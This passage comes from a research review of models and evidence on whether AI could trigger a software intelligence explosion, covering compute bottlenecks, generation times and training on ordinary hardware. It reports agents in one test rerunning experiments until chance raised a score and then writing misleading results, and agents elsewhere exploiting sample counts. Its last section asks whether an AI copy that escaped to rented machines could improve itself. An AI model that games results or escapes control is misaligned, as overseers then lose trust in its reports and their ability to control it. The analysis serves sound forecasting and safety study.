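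Davidson also argues that experiments, rather than compute, should be treated as the input, because researchers need experiments and a fixed supply of compute can run more of them as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so Y doubles whatever the value of ρ, and fixed compute no longer puts a ceiling on Y.

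This works only if experiments that use less compute are still informative. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training run, better algorithms make that run more capable but don't let fixed hardware do more runs of that size. Davidson points out that progress hasn't slowed as such experiments became scarcer. This is good evidence against the view that only near-frontier experiments matter, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute were also growing. Algorithms whose gains appear mainly at large scale also do little to reduce the compute that small experiments need.

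Davidson objects that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. With equal weights, doubling labour multiplies the pace by 1.38 at ρ = −0.4 and by 1.41 at ρ = 0. An economist would need extremely precise data to tell these values of ρ apart, yet adding more labour can raise the pace at most about sixfold at ρ = −0.4 and without limit at ρ = 0.

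This objection is strong, but it doesn't favour either side, since the bottleneck could also be worse than the factory estimates suggest. Davidson does have one reason to expect a milder bottleneck, which is that ρ tends to be higher in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production to use whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because working out how to do research with fewer experiments may itself take experiments.

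Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. Past searches partly support this. Small tests and early stopping cut the compute needed to find Primer by a factor of 21. But AI companies already use such shortcuts, so only part of such a gain is still available.

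Some improvements, such as faster code for the same calculation, need few or no experiments. Davidson argues that compute can bottleneck progress only if it blocks every route to better AI, since researchers can take whichever route stays open. But an open route may offer only limited gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of code that already reaches 50% of a chip's top speed, which can at most become twice as fast. If AI can speed up only improvements like these, progress will speed up briefly and then stall.

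### Davidson's estimate

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute bottlenecks would probably slow a software intelligence explosion only in its late stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that such an explosion happens despite the bottlenecks, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so on fixed hardware the whole increase has to come from software.

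If algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the 100,000-fold gain in this definition would normally take about ten and a half years. A ceiling of 5.7 would rule out that gain in one year, because even unlimited researchers could make algorithms only about 500 times as efficient in that time. With equal weights, the ceiling is high enough only if ρ is above about −0.3.

The requirement is easier to meet if progress is already faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one estimate of tenfold a year, at which a 100,000-fold gain would equal only five years of progress. In either case, the AI would need extra speed to make up for ideas getting harder to find. A company could also fall well short of Davidson's definition and still make several years of progress in one.

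### What companies' spending shows about σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose its mix of staff and compute to keep costs down, which implies

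ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of compute. As compute got cheaper relative to staff, the companies used much more of it per person. The estimated σ was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

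The results diverge because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 380 times as much per researcher, which implies a σ of 2.58. But if the largest training runs have also grown 380-fold, the company can afford only as many near-frontier experiments per researcher as before. Each experiment now costs 38 times as much relative to wages, yet the company hasn't replaced any with labour, which implies a σ of zero.

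Whitfill and Wu show that if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is below 1, software progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's development compute that year, which implies a very different ratio. If the true ratio stayed constant, assuming the wrong one wouldn't affect σ, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results.

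The problem is worse for the second result. A fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so the calculation contains no information about how many it actually ran. Davidson thinks this number fell. If it did, companies were making do with fewer experiments as experiments became more expensive, and the true σ is probably higher than the estimate.

The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but a σ below 1 makes researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, within Davidson's range, and a ceiling of about 325 with equal weights. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true σ could also be 1, which would mean no ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive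 Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, now calls these findings inconclusive.

### Dividing the chips

AI researchers compete with experiments for the same chips, so the compute needed to run each researcher affects the pace of progress. The calculation so far leaves this out by holding experiment compute fixed while labour grows.

Suppose a company has C chips for research. It gives a share s of them to AI researchers, each of which needs c chips, and the rest to experiments. With the Cobb–Douglas formula, output is proportional to

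[(1 − s)C]^γ × [sC ÷ c]^(1−γ)

Output is highest where moving one more chip in either direction would make no difference:

(1 − γ) ÷ s = γ ÷ (1 − s), so s = 1 − γ

The best share of compute for running researchers is therefore 1 − γ, however many chips (c) each researcher needs. If c halves, the same share runs twice as many researchers, and output rises by a factor of 2^(1−γ).

With γ = 0.5, a company that has 10,000 chips and needs one chip per researcher can run 5,000 researchers and use the other 5,000 chips for experiments. Its output is √(5,000 × 5,000) = 5,000. If each researcher needs only half a chip, the company can run 10,000 researchers on the same 5,000 chips, and output rises by 41% to √(5,000 × 10,000) ≈ 7,070. To double the original output, the company would have to run each researcher on a quarter of a chip.

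| γ, the exponent on experiments | Best share for researchers | Gain if running cost halves | Gain if it falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% | 1.59 times | 22 times |
| 1/2 | 50% | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 2/3 | 33% | 1.26 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.85 | 15% | 1.11 times | 2 times |

The last row corresponds to Dean's forecast for late 2027, in which the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments. If that is the best split, γ is about 0.85, and cutting the compute needed to run each researcher to a hundredth would only double the pace of research. A company whose AI researchers take little compute to run can therefore have a very large number of them without doing research much faster.

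If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for both researchers and experiments, output doubles for any value of γ, as long as the experiments remain as informative as before.

If AI researchers and experiments are complements, the best share of compute to use for running researchers falls as each researcher needs less of it. If ρ = −0.4 and half the chips run researchers at first, a tenfold fall in the compute needed per researcher reduces that share to about a third. The company then has plenty of researchers and gains more by giving them extra compute for experiments.

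The split that companies choose would be good evidence about γ, but they don't publish it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no data on how much research spending goes on running AI researchers. It quotes OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it may still be small. The growth suggests that OpenAI's models had become much more useful for research, or that the company had been using them too little.

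### When AI can do only part of the research

All these formulas treat AI researchers as full replacements for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. Tadepalli points out that a formula that simply adds up labour implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible.

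In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI to quickly become able to do more of the tasks, or the ones left to people will hold up everything else. The compute AI needs for each task must also fall quickly, or a fixed number of chips will be spread thinly over a growing number of tasks.

For each front, Tadepalli estimates a return that has to exceed 1. The return on capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw from these ranges. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves matters more to this result than all the other inputs combined.

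The 49% is probably too high, because the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Adding a fixed amount of this compute in Cobb–Douglas form would multiply both returns by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.5, the return on capability would still be about 1.7, but the return on efficiency would fall to 0.54, and progress would slow down instead of exploding. If experiments needed less compute as algorithms improved, that would offset some or all of this loss.

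### Testing AI researchers directly

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models with no prior exposure to the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

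On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading accounts of their results.

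Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data still failed to match SDPO fully. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. This suggests that the agents had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them. However, the test covered only one invention. Every agent also had the same compute budget, so the test can't show whether more compute would have helped.

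Inflated results also waste experiment compute, because somebody has to repeat the runs. Prime Intellect, a company that has AI agents look for faster ways to train a small language model, now accepts a record only if the average of eight fixed runs beats the target by a set margin. It added such rules after earlier agents exploited the number of samples.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the cost-effectiveness of agents and people. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two leading contestants' accounts of their work implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. METR then gave agents more than $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and looked for the budget at which people would have matched them. This "expenditure horizon" ranged from zero to $3,000, so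 even the best agents achieved only about a 1% improvement before people became more cost-effective.

METR's explanation is that agents quickly find the improvements within their reach and then run out. A second copy of the same agent would mostly find the same ones. More copies or more chips wouldn't remove this limit on the agents' ability. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which would suggest a high γ if the agents had spent their money well. METR thinks they didn't, because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and ran more tests than they needed.

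Contests like this one may still make agents look more capable than they are, because success is easy to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies where success was harder to check. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

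These findings could soon be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would sustain its own acceleration once each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by about 15%. Reports from Anthropic's engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since early 2025. That probably overstates the past gain, but the gain per point seems to be rising.

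### Experiments that vary the researchers' compute

None of these tests measures how well thinking can replace experiments. To measure that, a tester has to vary how much compute the AI researcher uses for thinking and see how much more it gets out of its experiments.

*TasteVal* (2026) does this with Claude Opus 5.0. The testers ran the model at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth version, they made it keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model's "compute multiplier", a measure of how efficiently it uses experiment compute, rose with the number of tokens it wrote, so more thinking made up for some experiment compute, at least over this range.

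*PrimeScientist* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI system that spends more of its tokens on planning. Given a million tokens for each of six tasks, this system made 112 research attempts, compared with 158 for a system that planned less, and its results were as good or better. It saved 29% of the attempts, which is tiny compared with the gains that a software intelligence explosion would need.

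Estimating ρ also requires varying the compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomising labour as well. Because such trials are expensive with human researchers, it suggests using AI labour, the amount of which could also be varied much more widely. The formula with equal weights implies that a hundred times the labour with the same experiment compute would make research 10 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 3.9 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, a difference that a trial could detect.

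## How fast could improvement go if each new model must be trained?

When an AI discovers a better training method, its developer must train a new model with that method before capabilities improve. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the largest training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear pile to illustrate the same delay.

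On fixed hardware, the compute that goes into a generation sets its length:

generation time = (experiment compute + training compute) ÷ available compute

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for development, and its next model takes 6 million chip-days of experiments and 3 million chip-days of training. Developing the model takes 90 days, 60 for experiments and 30 for training. Better AI researchers might learn as much from a tenth of the experiments, which would cut the total to 36 days. But the total can't fall below 30 days unless the training run also shrinks, however well they choose their experiments.

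Real generations take longer than this because some steps have to wait for others. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of work on self-improving AI, adds that checking each new system may take more resources than checking the last and that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next.

### A fixed generation time and a shrinking one

Suppose each generation doubles the AI's ability to do research and always takes 90 days. Its ability grows 16-fold after four generations and 256-fold after eight. But the AI can go through only a limited number of generations by any given date, so its ability on that date is finite, however large the gain from each generation.

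Now suppose each generation takes half as long as the one before:

90 + 45 + 22.5 + … = 90 ÷ (1 − ½) = 180 days

However many generations there are, they all fit within 180 days.

| Generation | Finishes on day, if all take 90 days | Length, if each takes half as long | Finishes on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 days | 90 |
| 2 | 180 | 45 days | 135 |
| 5 | 450 | 5.6 days | 174 |
| 10 | 900 | 4.2 hours | 179.8 |
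| 20 | 1,800 | 15 seconds | just under 180 |

To keep halving the generation time, the company has to make its algorithms more efficient faster than it makes its models bigger. By the definition of effective training compute,

training compute = effective training compute ÷ efficiency

If each model uses three times as much effective compute as the last and algorithms become three times as efficient, training takes just as long as before. To halve the training time, algorithms would have to become six times as efficient. The compute used for experiments would have to halve as well. If both kept halving with each generation, the company would do all its experiments and training for the twentieth model with about a 500,000th of the compute it used for the first.

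The halving is unlikely to go that far, but even a few rounds would bring the fifth generation forward from day 450 to day 174.

### The returns to research

Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff left out the delays in training and deploying each new AI, so Davidson adjusted the results for them by eye. The model estimated the length of takeoff from how much more effective compute was needed and how fast effective compute would grow. Davidson guessed that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. If only people did the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and takeoff would last eight years. A fuller model, in which AI gradually takes over the research, gave five years, and the median of many simulations was about three years.

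In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson then studied what happens on fixed hardware once AI does all the research. Their central quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They count any improvement as a software doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Each doubling of software then takes

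2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series ends after about 81 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, so even a fizzle could begin with very fast progress.

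To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. The most relevant data were for image recognition, where r was about 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other estimates were about 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out improvements in post-training and new abilities. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware had been growing throughout the period the data covered. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60% if hardware stayed fixed and people didn't intervene.

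Progress would soon slow down if r were 0.5 but accelerate rapidly if it were 2, so this evidence leaves the question open. Other estimates are also close to 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Tadepalli's return on efficiency, 1.07, is the ratio of two growth rates, 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for research inputs. If efficiency had grown a tenth more slowly, the result would be below 1. A fixed supply of compute for experiments could also cap progress, even if r is high.

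### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Eth and Davidson treated training time as a separate obstacle, which they thought would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. A developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. For example, if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, the developer can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time.

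If each run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, all the runs together take

first run ÷ (1 − k)

With a first run of two months, that comes to 20 months if k is 0.9 and 8 months if k is 0.75. But efficiency gains that go toward shorter training can't also make the model more capable, so software has to improve fast enough to do both.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow progress. He guessed that without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which halves the training time but leaves the model no more capable. Retraining slows a very fast explosion by a larger factor. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, it takes two doublings with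 retraining.

Davidson's spreadsheet models gave a longer delay. They begin with AI that has just automated all AI research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months capabilities take to go to infinity in the models. Davidson uses that point as a marker for the end of the explosion, though some other limit would stop it sooner.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
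|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concluded that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if the first training run takes 100 days. The delay is longer than in the simpler calculation because the spreadsheets start with a long run, while the simpler calculation assumes developers have been shortening their runs all along.

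Even these delays may be underestimates. The spreadsheets assume that half the compute is used to train a single model continuously, and that any extra training immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. A company that had to train each model from scratch would get no productivity gain from a new model until its training run finished.

### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the size of the acceleration in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ran many simulations with hardware fixed and found these probabilities:

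| Progress, at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The simulations start with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assumed that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that improvement would take 6 to 16 years at the recent rate.

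Their median for r was 1.2, which they reached by adjusting the image-recognition estimate:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms that need larger hardware | 1.7 |
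| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are rough guesses that change r by a large factor. The simulations draw r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, so r is above 1 in 58% of them. If the median were 0.8 with the same spread, r would be above 1 in 40%. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

They also ran a version with retraining, and the results hardly changed. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. But this version assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that each halving requires one extra doubling of software. It therefore shows that retraining matters little if developers can keep shortening their training runs, but it doesn't cover the case where they can't.

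Three years of recent progress is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If each generation takes 90 days, four fit into a year, so achieving that increase in a year requires each generation to multiply effective compute by 5.6. That looks possible, because at the median initial speed-up, software gains are worth about a factor of ten every 90 days. Ten years' progress in a year would require a factor of 316 per generation, which is much harder to believe. Only one generation fits into four months, so even three years' progress in that time would require a thousandfold gain from a single generation. The 60% estimate could therefore be right with 90-day generations, but the others depend on much shorter generations or on improvements that need no new training run.

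### Why a vertical asymptote needs ever shorter generations

In economic models of self-improvement, capability A often grows at a rate proportional to a power of A. If the power is above 1, the curve has a *vertical asymptote*, a date by which A passes every finite level. Ord argues that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous.

Suppose the growth rate is A², time runs in units of 90 days, and A starts at 1. If A grows continuously, it reaches infinity on day 90. If the AI improves in steps, adding A² at the end of each 90-day generation, A is only 2 on day 90. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and, on day 450, about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite.

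Ord shows that in a model with steps, an asymptote requires that the generation times add up to a finite total and that A grow without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and there is an asymptote even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

Many paths are therefore faster than exponential but have no asymptote:

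| Path | Faster than exponential? | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| A doubles every 90 days | no | no |
| A grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and so on | yes | no |
| A grows at a rate of A × log A (a double exponential) | yes | no |
| A adds A² every 90 days | yes | no |
| A adds 1 in each generation, and each takes half as long as the last | yes | yes |

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. With r at about 1.39 and software at first doubling every four and a half months, their continuous formula goes to infinity after about 17 months. If research instead depends on what the AI could do some fixed time earlier, capability no longer becomes infinite in finite time, however short the delay. It still follows a double exponential, and in the long run the total number of doublings rises by about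 39% over each delay period.

Ord's argument is a good reason to ignore any forecast date for infinite capability, though hardly anybody believed those dates. It is more useful as a reason to focus on the shortest generation time a developer can reach. Ord thinks progress would probably speed up while generations were getting shorter, then settle into faster exponential growth once they could shrink no further, and finally level off. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

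The shortest possible generation may be much shorter than three months. Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. If a whole generation, including experiments, took that long and improved the AI by 10%, the AI would improve about a million-fold in a year, with no asymptote. This is only an illustration, because a company can't do many experiments while one run occupies all its chips.

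It would also be hard to tell from early progress which path AI was on. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether there will be an asymptote, and suggests that developers report their generation times. Even telling acceleration from steady growth takes a lot of data. If r is 1.39 and each improvement is 10%, then by Li and colleagues' formula an observer would need to time about 29 improvements to tell the two apart with a 5% error rate. By then software would be 16 times as good. Real observers would need longer, because the formula assumes they know the starting rate and see every improvement.

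### Improvements that need no new training run

A developer can improve an AI without training a new model by making it run faster or by giving it better prompts, tools or *scaffolding*, the software that organises a model's work and lets it act as an agent. These changes can take effect within seconds, so the 30 days of training in the first example don't limit them. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single improvement to prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning often raises performance on particular tasks as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times.

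Davidson thinks such gains could allow a very fast takeoff if they are large enough. The spreadsheet results without retraining give a rough idea of the speed, since each improvement is applied immediately. But they also assume that improvements keep coming, which Ord doubts. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding may get somewhat better, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly unless the underlying model also improved.

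If Ord is right, these improvements shorten a generation without removing the limit. Suppose better tools let the company in the first example learn as much from half the experiments. The generation falls from 90 days to 60, and the 30-day training run now takes up half of it. Halving the experiments again would save only 15 more days.

Post-training is a more promising way around the limit, because it changes the model itself. A developer can keep improving the same model without repeating its pre-training, although *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says it is unclear how far this can go. Post-training also isn't necessarily quick. Eth and Davidson described fine-tuning in early 2025 as taking far less time than pre-training, but getting longer. If post-training grows to 95% of the compute in training runs, as Dean expected, skipping pre-training would save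 only 5% of that compute.

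## Could an AI improve itself on ordinary hardware?

Estimates of generation time usually assume that an AI can use its developer's data centre. Zoellner's argument concerned an AI without one, such as a copy that has escaped to a few rented machines. For an AI to improve itself on a personal computer or a handful of chips, the hardware must meet three thresholds. It must be able to run a model good enough to do AI research, run the experiments needed to find better algorithms, and train a model that uses them. Writers often treat these thresholds as one, for example by taking a good model that runs on a home computer as a sign that it could have been built on one.

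### Running a capable model

Epoch AI compared the best downloadable models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The policy implication, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), is that any new frontier ability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

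More recent figures cover open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) of any size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. As of 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at 6-7 months for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

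The leading open-weight models are generally too large for a gaming card. But Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged by 5 to 22 months, no less than the small ones did, and the gap seems to have narrowed since. So six months to a year is still a reasonable guess for the lag on a gaming card in late 2026.

The lag in everyday use is probably longer, because developers of small models often tune them to particular benchmarks. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

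A gaming card can also run few copies of a model. The largest models in Epoch AI's comparison have about 40 billion parameters, so each token takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The RTX 5090 has a top speed of about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 10% of that speed, it produces 250 tokens a second, enough for 25 copies at roughly human speed if their context fits in memory. The hardware that trains a large model can run tens or hundreds of thousands of copies.

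### Training one

Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, shows what one person can do with a few rented chips. The model has 3.85 billion parameters and learned from 65.3 billion tokens in 43 hours on eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. By the 6ND rule, that took

6 × 3.85 × 10⁹ × 6.53 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

There are 204 periods of 43 hours in a year, so the same eight chips could do about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP a year, for roughly $200,000 in rent. A personal computer with an RTX 5090 running at 40% of its top speed could do

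2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

| Training run | Compute | Time on eight B200s | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vergnes's model | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 43 hours | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 13 years | 1,600 years |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 years | 2,000 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 65 years | 8,000 years |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 320 years | 40,000 years |

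*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025. The times for the gaming card are optimistic, because its 32 gigabytes of memory are far too small to train the larger models.

Vergnes's model scores 0.384 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2. That is a good result for $998, but neither model is capable enough to do AI research.

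Narrow abilities take much less compute. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small Transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require working out the rule behind a few pairs of grids. Many large language models do worse. But this model was trained only on such puzzles, and it scored only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

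An AI that already runs on a gaming card could also fine-tune itself instead of training a successor from scratch. Fine-tuning a 40-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or eight hours on the RTX 5090. A billion tokens would take five weeks. To fit the job in memory, the AI would have to change only a small share of its parameters, which limits how much it could learn.

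### Discovering better algorithms

Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed little compute, but humans, not AIs, found them. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent search for such innovations. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better.

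gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Their gains added up, and they carried over when Karpathy applied them to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Some of that gain came from design changes that people had already tried there.

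The experiments themselves could run on ordinary hardware. At five minutes each, 700 trials take 58 hours on one H100, and a gaming card a fifth as fast could run them in 12 days. But the agent that chose the changes was a commercial model running in a data centre. The test of whether the gains carried over to a larger model was also weak, because that model was "still fairly small" (Fortune, 2026).

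Other small experiments have given misleading results. The New Guard, a little-known website, describes 127 autoresearch experiments on a laptop's graphics chip. Every clever technique made the model worse, and only speeding it up helped. In five minutes on a slow chip, a model trains on very little text, so any change that lets it process more will improve it. An AI could not rely on these results to improve longer training runs on faster chips.

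*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that several of the agent's findings reversed when it moved from an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters to one with 22 million. Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images, lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised the larger one's by 0.77. The number of image classes also rose from 10 to 100, so model size may not be the cause of the reversals. More worrying for an AI working alone, the agent carried the old settings over and didn't check them until a person told it to.

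In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small experiments mislead mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. They trained language models with as few as 4 million parameters, each in under an hour on one GPU, and varied settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no clear relation between scale and loss. A relation appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Tuning matters less as models grow. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

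As a test, Lourie and colleagues returned to the question of where in a Transformer to rescale its internal numbers, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Using small models, they reached the answer that developers now accept. A run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million, so the whole experiment took only about 4.6 times as much compute as one billion-parameter run. If a billion-parameter run uses 20 tokens per parameter, the total was about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take 80 days on an RTX 5090 or 16 hours on Vergnes's eight chips.

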